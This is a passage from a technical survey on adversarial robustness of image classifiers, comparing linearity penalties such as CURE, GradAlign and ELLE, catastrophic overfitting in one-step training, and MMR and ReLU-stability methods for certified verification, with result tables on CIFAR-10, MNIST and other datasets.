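The step h is 1.5. The paper gives pixel values from 0 to 255, but on that scale the step would move each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.03 grey levels, and few gradients would change much. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the same step moves each value by about 7 grey levels, close to the attack radius of 8. The experiments probably used the 0 to 1 scale, though this is worth checking before reusing the setting.

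| Dataset, radius and network | Attack steps | CURE: clean / attacked | Adversarial training: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ResNet-18 | 20 | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide ResNet | 20 | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |
| SVHN, 12/255, ResNet-18 | 10 | 91.1% / 28.4% | 93% / 33% |

SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs. CURE needs two backward passes per update and was run for 20 epochs on an already trained network. Strong adversarial training needs about ten passes per update and trains the network from scratch.

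More attack steps barely changed the wide network's accuracy, which was 41.1% after 100 steps. When Qin and colleagues attacked a published CURE network with their own strongest method, its accuracy was 37.6%. Their softplus version of CURE reached 45.4%, but adversarial training of the same architecture reached 48.8%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature causes the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Their experiment shows that training with a penalty, without adversarial examples, can produce much of that robustness. It is weaker evidence that lower curvature is the cause. Halving every gradient cuts the penalty to a quarter, so CURE may also work by making gradients smaller.

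### How one-step training collapses

The least expensive form of adversarial training uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input coordinate by the full radius ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

If the gradient is constant throughout the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, this single step finds the worst perturbation exactly. Otherwise, it can produce a harmless one.

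FGSM training often works for a while and then fails abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one such run on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0%. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone monitoring only that attack would have thought the model had become more robust. In the same epoch, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, which means the two gradients had become almost perpendicular.

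They then reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter became an edge detector that amplifies noise. On a clean image most of its units were off, and slight random noise switched nearly half of them on, so the noise moved the image across many activation boundaries. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. That filter caused most of the nonlinearity, although we can't tell from this test how much robustness came back. In deep networks they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

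A popular remedy had been to start FGSM from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this helps because it shortens the perturbation, not because it adds randomness. After clipping to the allowed radius, the average perturbation is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255, and the tangent is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with a 7/255 step reached 45.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.6% for the random start. With the full 8/255 step, it reached only 36.4%, even when they stopped training before the collapse.

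### GradAlign

GradAlign keeps the gradient's direction steady, so that the single FGSM step stays accurate. The penalty is

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

where η is uniform random noise within the radius. It is zero when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. Training adds this penalty to the loss on FGSM examples.

Shrinking all the gradients does not reduce the GradAlign penalty, because the cosine ignores length. For the same reason, the penalty misses nonlinearity that changes only the gradient's length. If B's slope rose from 1 to 7 at its boundary instead of falling to −5, the departure from the tangent would still be 0.6, but the penalty would be zero.

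Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared it with other ways of stabilizing FGSM training, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attack took 50 steps from each of 10 starting points.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Attacked, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM + penalty on gradient size | 77.5% | 46.7% | 56.4% | 13.6% |
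| FGSM + CURE penalty | 80.2% | 47.3% | 62.4% | 25.4% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Two-step adversarial training | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

At 8/255, making gradients smaller prevented the collapse about as well as aligning them. At 16/255, results with the penalty on gradient size varied widely between runs, while GradAlign and the CURE penalty remained reliable. This is some of the best evidence that the steadiness of the gradient matters separately from its size.

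On SVHN at 8/255, GradAlign reached 42.1% accuracy under attack, ten points below ten-step training, though their clean accuracy was similar. On ImageNet it didn't help at 2/255 or 4/255, because plain FGSM didn't collapse at those radii.

GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because its penalty contains a gradient with respect to the input, which training has to differentiate again with respect to the weights (double backpropagation). Judging by the number of gradient computations, two-step adversarial training should take about 1.5 times as long as FGSM, and ten-step training about 5.5 times as long. By this estimate, two-step training is faster than GradAlign, and at 8/255 it was also slightly more robust. At 16/255, two-step training usually collapsed, so GradAlign was worth the extra training time.

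Aligning gradients may be unnecessary. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that aligning the class scores instead halved the training time and improved the results. They then removed the alignment term and found that adding noise to the training images was enough.

### ELLE compares values instead of gradients

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid double backpropagation by using only values of the loss. ELLE (Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement) draws two random points a and b from the ball around a training input, and a random number α between 0 and 1. The penalty is

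[ℓ((1 − α)a + αb) − (1 − α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b)]²

A linear function's value at a mixture of two points equals the same mixture of its values at those points, so the bracket is zero. For B, with a = 0, b = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the value at the midpoint is 0.1 and the average of the end values is −0.2, so the penalty is 0.09. For A, the midpoint value and the average differ by only 0.000005. In a smooth network, the bracket is approximately −α(1 − α)/2 times the second derivative along the line from a to b, so minimising the penalty reduces curvature. The penalty also detects a bend between the points in a ReLU network, even though the network's outputs have no such curvature.

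Comparing values has another advantage in a ReLU network. Let b₀ be the position of B's boundary, currently 0.1. The slope at x = 0.2 is −5 wherever b₀ lies between 0 and 0.2, so a penalty on the difference in slopes does not push the boundary outwards. The departure from the tangent at x = 0.2 is 6(0.2 − b₀), which shrinks as the boundary moves outwards. ELLE and LLR can therefore push boundaries outwards, and they push hardest where the slope changes most. CURE and GradAlign act mainly on the slopes, apart from a weaker signal through the curvature of the loss.

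A variant called ELLE-A applies the penalty only when needed. The penalty's weight starts at zero, jumps to a maximum whenever the measured nonlinearity is more than two standard deviations above its past average, and then decays.

On CIFAR-10, 30 epochs of training took 5.1 minutes with FGSM alone, 6.3 minutes with ELLE and 15.9 minutes with GradAlign. Ten-step adversarial training would take roughly 28 minutes, estimated from the number of gradients as before. In slides on ELLE, Abad Rocamora and colleagues put the overhead of ten-step training at about ten times. ELLE needs more memory because it uses three extra points for each training image.

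The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard and demanding collection of attacks, for a ResNet-18 variant. N-FGSM is FGSM training with strong noise added to the images first. This version of LLR is simplified and checks one random perturbation instead of searching for the worst one.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Attacked, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified LLR | 75.0% | 42.2% | 42.8% | 16.9% |
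| CURE | 77.7% | 43.6% | 52.5% | 18.3% |
| GradAlign | 80.5% | 44.7% | 44.4% | 17.5% |
| ELLE | 80.1% | 42.8% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| ELLE-A | 79.8% | 44.3% | 59.2% | 18.0% |
| N-FGSM | not given | 44.8% | 61.2% | 20.6% |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 79.1% | 47.0% | 59.6% | 24.8% |

ELLE-A performs about as well as GradAlign in well under half the training time. Neither beats N-FGSM, which has no linearity penalty. Ten-step training outperforms all the other methods, by over four points at 16/255.

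ELLE is most useful where N-FGSM fails. With a larger network, 200 epochs and a radius of 26/255, N-FGSM ended at 0% accuracy under a 20-step attack and ELLE at 14.3%. At 8/255 on the same schedule, N-FGSM did better, with 41.9% against ELLE's 39.4%. Adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.2% to 26.4% on SVHN at 12/255. On ImageNet at 8/255, the same combination raised accuracy under a 50-step attack from 13.3% to 14.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 43.3% to 38.0%.

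Such comparisons depend heavily on the weight chosen for each method. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tuned GradAlign's weight to 0.2 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 2.0 for CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and 2.5 for SVHN at 8/255. With their settings, GradAlign reached 20.6% under AutoAttack at 16/255, three points more than in the table above. *SORA* (2026), a later paper on fast adversarial training, fixes GradAlign's weight at 0.2 for every dataset and architecture, which could easily understate GradAlign's performance in settings other than CIFAR-10 at small radii.

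*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) used ELLE's formula to measure how far the loss departs from linearity around 10,000 ImageNet images. The average error was about 100 times smaller after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and a penalty on gradient size produced a similar drop. The formula squares the departure from linearity, so gradients a tenth as large would be enough to produce such a drop, even if the loss curved just as much relative to its slope.

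### Does nonlinearity cause the collapse?

The strongest evidence that a linearity penalty improves robustness comes from adding it to training methods that otherwise fail. Abad Rocamora and colleagues added it to one-step versions of AdvMixUp and TRADES on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 38.2% for AdvMixUp and from 0.01% to 17.6% for TRADES. The collapse of another method, N-FGSM, also coincided with a loss of linearity. In a 200-epoch run at a radius of 18/255, ELLE's measure of nonlinearity rose sharply when N-FGSM collapsed around epoch 30.

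But linearity isn't the only safeguard against the collapse. Adding noise to the training images often prevents it, as does penalising gradient size at moderate radii. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concludes from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. Some loss of linearity is evidently harmless, since in the runs of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, networks trained with FGSM were already about ten times less linear than those trained with ELLE during the first 15 epochs, well before the collapse.

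Penalising non-linearity does not fully replace training on adversarial examples either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign without FGSM examples gave little robustness. On SVHN at 12/255, ELLE kept 5.1% accuracy when trained without attacks and 32.2% when trained with them. A loss can be linear and still rise steeply towards a misclassification. CURE and LLR do better without training on adversarial examples, probably because both penalise non-linearity in damaging directions instead of random ones, and LLR also penalises the gradient term.

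*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) looks at what the network gains from becoming nonlinear. It likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network respond in a special way to inputs containing a certain trigger. On this view, the FGSM perturbation becomes a trigger that the network learns to recognize and answer correctly, which lowers the training loss without making the network robust to anything else. That would explain why accuracy under FGSM jumps to 86.7%, about the level for clean images, just as accuracy under stronger attacks vanishes.

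The same paper tests whether restraining the weights prevents this. With an ℓ2 penalty on the weights, robustness still disappeared late in training. Clipping them helped somewhat, but training was unstable and could collapse again at any point. Limiting the size of the weights therefore does not reliably prevent the problem, even if their drift contributes to it.

The backdoor and nonlinearity accounts are compatible. To treat a perturbed image as a special case, a network has to respond differently at the end of the FGSM step than its gradient at the start would predict, which is a departure from linearity. This shortcut would then explain why nonlinearity lowers the training loss, and a linearity penalty would work by raising the loss when the network uses the shortcut. Noise could also block the shortcut by making the trigger harder to recognize, which would explain why N-FGSM often succeeds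 without a linearity penalty.

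## Checking robustness: certificates, attacks and verification time

The accuracies under attack in the previous section are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower any of them. Tests of MMR and of the ReLU stability loss also include certificates, which give lower bounds on robust accuracy. The gap between the two bounds is the share of test points that the network classifies correctly under attack but that have not been proved robust.

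### What MMR proves on four datasets

Croce and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Their networks were small. One had a single hidden layer of 1,024 units. Another had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 units, for a total of about 4,800 hidden units with an MNIST image as input.

The lower bound on robust error combined the results of a 40-step gradient attack, an attack that searches linear regions without using gradients, and any adversarial examples that an exact solver found. For the upper bound, an image counted as certified if either of two methods could prove it robust. One was the exact solver, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The other was a faster method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines and calculates how far the class scores could move.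 This method never wrongly certifies an image, but it can fail to certify a robust one.

Wong and Kolter also use this calculation to train networks, by minimizing its upper bound on the loss within the radius. Training that optimizes a provable bound is called certified training, and it was MMR's main competitor.

The table gives the lower and upper bounds on robust test error for the convolutional networks at the ℓ∞ radius shown. A single number means the two bounds are equal. The ReLU stability results come from Xiao's team and cover the full test sets, while the others cover the first 1,000 test images.

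| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Traffic signs, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0–100% | 96.0–100% | 63.0–99.5% | 91.0–100% |
| Adversarial | 3.0–100% | 21.5–73.0% | 29.5–81.0% | 52.5–88.5% |
| Wong and Kolter | 4.4% | 32.4% | 36.1–36.6% | 46.6–48.0% |
| ReLU stability | 4.9–5.7% | not tested | not tested | 50.1–54.1% |
| MMR | 6.0% | 33.2–33.6% | 49.5–49.6% | 57.5–61.0% |
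| MMR + adversarial | 3.6% | 26.6–30.7% | 38.3–38.4% | 47.9–54.2% |

MMR closes most of the gap between the lower bound on robust error found by attacks and the upper bound proved by certificates. On MNIST, adversarial training alone left the robust error somewhere between 3.0% and 100%, while adding MMR allowed it to be determined exactly, at 3.6% on the images tested. MMR also makes networks provably more robust than ordinary training does, since its upper bound is below the ordinary network's lower bound on all four datasets.

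MMR doesn't clearly make networks more robust than adversarial training does. By itself, it did worse under attack on every dataset in the table. Adding it to adversarial training lowered the error under attack only on CIFAR-10, from 52.5% to 47.9%. This error counts images the network already got wrong as well as those where an attack succeeded. On traffic signs, it was 38.3% with both methods and 29.5% with adversarial training alone. The network trained with adversarial training alone may have weaknesses that the attacks missed, but the upper bound on its error, 81.0%, is too loose to tell.

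The comparison with Wong and Kolter's training depends on the network. With the convolutional network, combining MMR with adversarial training was provably more robust on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while Wong and Kolter's training was provably more robust on traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the ranges for robust error just overlap, although Wong and Kolter's upper bound is six points lower. With the one-layer network, their training had the lower upper bound on all three datasets tested. Overall, their training had the lower upper bound in five of the seven ℓ∞ comparisons, but the combination had a lower clean error in all seven.

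In ℓ2, Wong and Kolter's training had the smaller upper bound in six of seven comparisons. Croce and colleagues expected this because the exact solver almost always ran out of time in ℓ2, so they had to rely on the certificate that Wong and Kolter's training directly optimizes.

### What the region term contributes

MMR's penalty has a region term and a decision term, so its results alone don't show what larger regions achieve. To find out, Croce and colleagues trained networks with only the decision term and compared them with networks that had both terms and a similar clean error. They measured two average ℓ2 distances over 1,000 test images. The certified radius is the distance within which Wong and Kolter's method proves that the class can't change. The attack radius is the length of the perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong search for short perturbations, finds to change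 the class. The true average distance to the nearest class change lies between the two.

| Dataset and hidden layers | Both terms: certified | Both terms: attack | Decision term only: certified | Decision term only: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 0.20 | 1.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 1.15 |
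| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Dropping the region term always reduced the certified radius, by 30–49% in the one-layer networks and by 58–81% in the ten-layer ones. It had no consistent effect on the attack radius. In the one-layer MNIST network, the attack radius stayed at 1.69 while the certified radius halved. In the one-layer Fashion-MNIST network, the attack radius rose from 0.85 to 1.30, which suggests the region term may have made that network less robust.

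The traffic-sign networks are the exception. Their certified radii with both terms, 0.69 and 0.64, exceed their attack radii without the region term, 0.63 and 0.48. The networks with the region term are therefore provably more robust on average, and a better attack could not change that. So the region term can increase robustness, but across the six comparisons it made robustness provable much more reliably than it increased it.

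The certified radius also extends well beyond the linear region on some datasets. In the one-layer MNIST network trained with MMR, the guarantee from the image's own region averaged 0.22. Checking up to five neighbouring regions raised it to 0.29, but Wong and Kolter's method certified 0.69. The region term seems to help even outside the image's own region by keeping most ReLUs stable, which tightens the bounds. On traffic signs, however, all three methods gave 0.69.

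Another experiment suggests that smaller gradients can do much of the same work. Cross-Lipschitz regularization, an earlier method, penalizes differences between the gradients of the class scores and has no term for activation boundaries. Croce and colleagues evaluated it on the one-layer MNIST network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3:

| Training | Robust test error |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2.6–16.9% |
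| Cross-Lipschitz | 2.5–7.2% |
| MMR | 5.9–8.8% |
| MMR + adversarial | 3.8–6.4% |
| Wong and Kolter | 2.4–5.2% |

The gradient penalty gave a better upper bound than MMR alone, although it does not directly enlarge linear regions. It may have enlarged them indirectly, as another gradient penalty described later in this section did. Measuring the region margins of the Cross-Lipschitz network would help to test this.

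### Exact distances as a test of attacks

When the decision margin is no larger than the region margin, it equals the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the class. This condition hardly ever holds after ordinary training. Training with MMR makes it common in some networks but has almost no effect in others.

| Dataset | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
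| Traffic signs | 99.97% | 94.86% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.22% | 9.90% | 0.09% |
| MNIST | 0.20% | 0.06% | 0.00% |

These are the shares of test images with an exact ℓ2 distance after MMR training. With ordinary training, the highest share was 1.12%, for the one-layer traffic-sign network. (Croce and colleagues also report exact solutions for 12,596 of the 12,630 traffic-sign images in that network, which is 99.73% and not 99.97%.)

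The convolutional networks have several times as many hidden units as the others, which probably explains why exact distances are so rare for them. Each unit adds an activation boundary, and the distance is exact only if all of these are further from the data point than the decision boundary is. On MNIST, the decision boundaries are also relatively far away, so an activation boundary is usually closer.

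Exact distances can be used to check how accurate an attack is. In the one-layer traffic-sign network, the Carlini–Wagner attack overestimated the smallest perturbation by at least 10% for 2,330 images, or 18.5% of the test set, and by at least 20% for 1,145 of them. The largest overestimate was 235%. The attack was usually close, but it made some images seem far more robust than they were. It took 16,327 seconds, while the region-based method took 1,701 seconds to find exact distances for some images and lower bounds for the rest.

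### Robustness in several norms at once

Croce and Hein tested networks against perturbations from any of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, which on MNIST had radii 1, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. An image counted as certified only if the verification methods proved robustness in all three balls, and as vulnerable if an attack succeeded in any of them.

MMR-Universal, which enlarges ℓ1 and ℓ∞ margins together, was the only method with a useful upper bound on all four datasets. The table compares it with adversarial training on all three norms and with the best upper bound from any other method.

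| Dataset | MMR-Universal | Adversarial, three norms | Best other upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.4–20.8% | 4.9–100% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 43.5–52.9% | 29.6–100% | 86.8% |
| Traffic signs | 51.6–52.4% | 45.2–100% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.8–64.6% | 57.1–100% | 98.0% |

Even certified training usually failed this test, because it covered only one norm. On traffic signs, MMR-Universal was provably more robust than every other method except adversarial training on three norms, because its upper bound on robust error, 52.4%, was below their lower bounds.

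Adversarial training on three norms did better under attack than MMR-Universal on every dataset, by up to 14 points. The clear benefit of MMR-Universal, as with ordinary MMR, is provable robustness.

### Why stable ReLUs make verification faster

An exact verifier has to consider both states of every unstable ReLU. The solver in these experiments uses mixed-integer programming, which combines linear constraints with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that a unit's pre-activation z can range from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. The solver represents the unit's output a with a switch d and four constraints:

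a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z − l(1 − d), a ≤ u·d

The constraints force a to equal z when d is 1, so the unit is on, and to equal zero when d is 0, so the unit is off. A stable unit needs no switch because its output is always z or always zero. With k unstable units, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of switch values, but a good solver can rule out most without checking each one.

A verifier can check the three-unit network on the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0.5). The first two pre-activations stay between 0.3 and 0.7, so those units are stable. The third ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, so it needs a switch, and the verifier solves one linear problem with the unit on and another with it off. The smallest possible score difference is 0.2 in both cases, which proves that the prediction stays at class A throughout the ball. This ball extends past the linear region, since the region margin is only 0.075.

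MMR made such problems far easier to solve for the MNIST convolutional network at a radius of 0.1. With ordinary training, the solver took almost 2,000 minutes to process 1,000 images and settled very few of them. With MMR, it took 35 to 79 minutes, depending on the penalty's weight, and settled at least 99.3%.

The difference is probably larger than these times show, because the ordinary network's time mostly reflects the limit of 120 seconds per image, which adds up to 2,000 minutes over 1,000 images. Verification got faster as the weight on MMR was raised to λ = 2. It slowed again at λ = 3 because the network was less robust and its remaining cases were harder to decide.

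#### Stability loss and sparse weights

Xiao and colleagues tested their stability loss by adding it to networks that already had adversarial training, sparse weights and fewer ReLUs. The table shows accuracy under a 40-step attack and the share of images that the verifier proved robust within 120 seconds.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Attacked, without loss | Attacked, with loss | Proved, without loss | Proved, with loss |
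|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.12% | 95.13% | 91.58% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 93.14% | 93.14% | 86.45% | 89.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.64% | 92.05% | 77.99% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.58% | 49.92% | 45.53% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.28% | 26.78% | 7.09% | 20.27% |

On MNIST, the loss barely changed accuracy under attack but raised provable robust accuracy by 2.7 to 3.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it nearly tripled provable robust accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by 4.5 points. The true robust accuracy there is between 20.27% and 26.78% with the loss and between 7.09% and 31.28% without it, so the loss narrowed the uncertainty but may have either raised or lowered robust accuracy.

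Average verification time fell by a factor of 4 to 13 on MNIST and 1.6 to 3.7 on CIFAR-10. Weighting the loss more heavily cut the number of unstable ReLUs in the MNIST network to 16% of the number without it and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered clean accuracy by one point.

Most of the improvement over plain adversarial training, however, came before Xiao's team added the stability loss. Starting from an adversarially trained MNIST network, they made these changes in turn:

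| Training, with each change added | Average time per image | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 2,970 s | 19.00% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 22 s | 82.17% |
| Removal of very small weights | 11.7 s | 89.13% |
| Removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 6.4 s | 91.58% |
| Stability loss | 0.49 s | 94.33% |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of one hour per image. The ℓ1 penalty, which drives many weights to zero, made verification about 135 times faster. It simplifies the solver's constraints and also stabilizes many ReLUs, so we can't fully separate these two effects in this experiment.

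A larger network can be harder to verify even if it is more robust under attack. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Xiao's larger network kept 93.25% accuracy under attack, compared with 92.05% for the smaller one. But the verifier could prove only 59.60% of images robust, compared with 80.68%, partly because it was slower on the larger network.

#### Fewer regions are not always the reason

In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that solving time doesn't depend only on linear regions. They trained 1,080 two-input networks to approximate standard test functions, then timed a solver as it looked for each network's lowest output. With only two inputs, they could count every linear region in the domain.

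A strong ℓ1 penalty reduced the number of regions by 72% and made the solver about 36 times faster. But the two weakest penalties made the solver 3.6 and 4.8 times faster while changing the number of regions by less than 10%. These penalties narrowed the solver's range for each pre-activation and let it identify more units as stable.

Tightening these ranges after training reduced solving time by 43%. The network and its regions stayed the same, so only the solver's information about them had improved. Dropout, which switches units off at random during training, had the opposite effect to the ℓ1 penalty. It produced about four times as many regions and made solving five to six times slower.

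The averages cover only problems that the solver finished both with and without each change. The solver also searched a whole two-dimensional domain, whereas certifying an image means searching a small ball in hundreds of dimensions. Still, verification time depends on the weights and the quality of the bounds as well as on the regions, so faster verification doesn't prove that the regions have grown.

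#### Grafting on larger networks

Linearity grafting replaces unstable ReLUs with linear units, which removes the region boundaries those ReLUs create. Chen and colleagues found that it improved certifiable robustness on CIFAR-10 by more than 30%, without certified training. It also allowed adversarially trained networks with 17 million parameters to undergo complete verification, which can in principle determine for every image whether the network is robust.

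That is far larger than the networks in the MMR experiments. But the earlier three-unit example showed that grafting can make a network easier to certify but less robust, so certified accuracy alone doesn't show whether grafting improved robustness.

### Does adversarial training enlarge regions by itself?

The adversarial training loss has no term for region size, but the linear regions around data points often grow anyway. Roth and colleagues offer a partial explanation by linking adversarial training to a penalty on the Jacobian.

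The relevant quantity is the Jacobian's operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in the input. A standard way to find this norm is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a trial direction by the Jacobian and then by its transpose, turning it towards the direction that the network stretches most. A gradient attack is similar in that its forward pass computes how a perturbation changes the scores, and its backward pass turns that change into a new direction for the input.

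Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training is equivalent to penalizing the operator norm under three conditions. The whole ball of allowed perturbations must lie inside one linear region, the attack must take extremely large steps before projecting back into the ball, and the attack's loss must measure the distance between the original and perturbed class scores.

The theorem can't explain why regions grow, because its first condition requires them to be large enough already. In practice, the ball usually contains many activation boundaries. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence still holds approximately if the Jacobian stays nearly constant throughout the ball, as it did in their robust networks but not in ordinary ones. The argument is therefore weaker for the early stages of adversarial training.

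Their experiments went beyond the theorem by comparing a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially with one trained using an explicit penalty on the operator norm at each training image. They chose the penalty's weight so that the two networks had the same clean accuracy. The networks were about equally robust, and both had larger regions than an ordinary network around test images but not around random points. Neither training method rewards large regions, so region growth may be a by-product of making the network less sensitive near its data.

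A penalty on the size of each layer's weights, which does not depend on the data, barely changed robustness or the operator norm around test images. Reducing sensitivity therefore seems to help only if training reduces it near the data.

This growth is not enough to make verification easy. In Xiao's adversarially trained MNIST network, nearly a third of the hidden units were still unstable at a radius of 0.1.

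Certificates from Croce and colleagues are consistent with this. In the one-layer MNIST network, adversarial training increased the attack radius from 0.98 to 1.23 but reduced the certified radius from 0.34 to 0.25.

#### Fewer pieces along a line

Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces along straight lines in robustly trained networks. The reduction was greatest with DiffAI, a form of certified training that calculates bounds for a whole set of inputs at once.

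The density of linear pieces along a line also depended on the line's direction. In one comparison, a line towards an adversarial example in an ordinary network had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction. The ratio was 1.22 after adversarial training and 0.98 after DiffAI. Ordinary networks were therefore more broken up in the directions an attacker would choose, which counting only along random lines would miss. The DiffAI networks showed no such tendency.

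These correlations can't show that larger regions cause robustness. A robust training method may reduce gradients, make weights sparser and move boundaries together, and any of these could account for the improvement. Robustness could also cause the larger regions, if a network trained to respond less to small input changes ends up with fewer boundaries nearby. And a line that crosses fewer regions may still have one sharp change of slope that flips the prediction.

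A better test is to change region size while holding the other properties as constant as possible. The MMR ablation comes closest to this, but the region term can also change gradients and weights. One could better isolate the effect of region size by training several networks with matched clean errors and gradient sizes but different penalties on activation boundaries.

### How flat regions can mislead an attack

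Large regions create a problem for checking robustness with gradients. An attack can fail because the loss is so flat that the gradient gives no direction to follow. The attacks described in the previous section fail for a different reason: the loss is jagged, so the gradient is accurate only over a short distance.

Suppose a network with one input has a score difference of 1 up to x = 0.09, which then falls with a slope of −200. The prediction changes at x = 0.095. A gradient attack with a radius of 0.1 that starts at the data point, x = 0, finds a gradient of zero and never moves. If the attack starts at a random point between −0.1 and 0.1, it has a 5% chance of landing on the slope. The linear region around the data point is large and the gradient there is stable, but an adversarial example still lies within the radius.

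Random starts may work even less well for images, because random noise moves the input only a little in any one direction. An attack could restart many times and stay in the same flat region each time.

The loss can also be flat where the class scores are not. In the three-unit network, the score difference at (1, 0.5) is 0.6. Multiplying the last layer by 1,000 raises it to 600 without moving any boundary. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss includes the probability of the wrong class as a factor, and this probability is then about e⁻⁶⁰⁰. Single-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient can't start, even though the nearest point of the other class is still only 0.212 away.

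An attack on the score difference avoids this problem, because the gradient of the difference remains large. It would not help in the one-input example, where the score difference is also flat. An attack that doesn't use gradients might succeed there, as might adversarial examples made for a different network.

Another useful check is to increase the attack radius until a successful attack is guaranteed to exist. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network assigns that grey image to one class, so it can be robust only on images of that class. With ten equally common classes, accuracy under a competent attack should therefore be at most 10%. If accuracy is much higher, the attack is failing and its results at smaller radii are suspect.

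Croce and Hein also warn that attacks can greatly underestimate how vulnerable a classifier is. When certificates and attacks give the same result, as they did for MMR on MNIST, flat regions can't have caused the attacks to miss any adversarial examples within the radius. Most of the linearity penalties in the previous section have only attack results, so for them this remains possible.

### How the results compare with other certified training

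Even in 2018, penalties on activation boundaries were not the best way to achieve certified robustness on harder problems. Xiao's paper compares its results with those of several certified training methods. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, an improved version of Wong and Kolter's training certified 96.33% of images and DiffAI certified 96.60%. MMR combined with adversarial training did about as well, at 96.4%.

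On CIFAR-10, the penalties certified a smaller share of test images than other training methods. At 2/255, the improved version of Wong and Kolter's training certified 53.89%, compared with 45.93% for the stability loss and 45.8% for MMR with adversarial training. At about 8/255, DiffAI certified 35.20%, compared with 20.27% for the stability loss. The networks, numbers of test images and exact radii differ somewhat, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap at the larger radius. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs.

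The main MMR and ReLU stability experiments date from 2018 to 2020, so they don't show how these penalties would compare with certified training in 2026. The verification times are also dated. Plate's results show that better bounds can make a solver substantially faster on the same network, so a modern verifier might prove much more about the older adversarially trained networks than the original verifier could.

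Although the older numbers are dated, Han and Kim (2025) still treat unstable ReLUs as the main source of error in certificates. A fair test of MMR or a stability loss today would compare it with a current certified training method, using the same architecture, radius and current verifier for both.

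## Checking whether explanations become more stable

A gradient explanation stays the same within a linear region, but a small step across an activation boundary can produce a different one while barely changing the prediction or even the scores.

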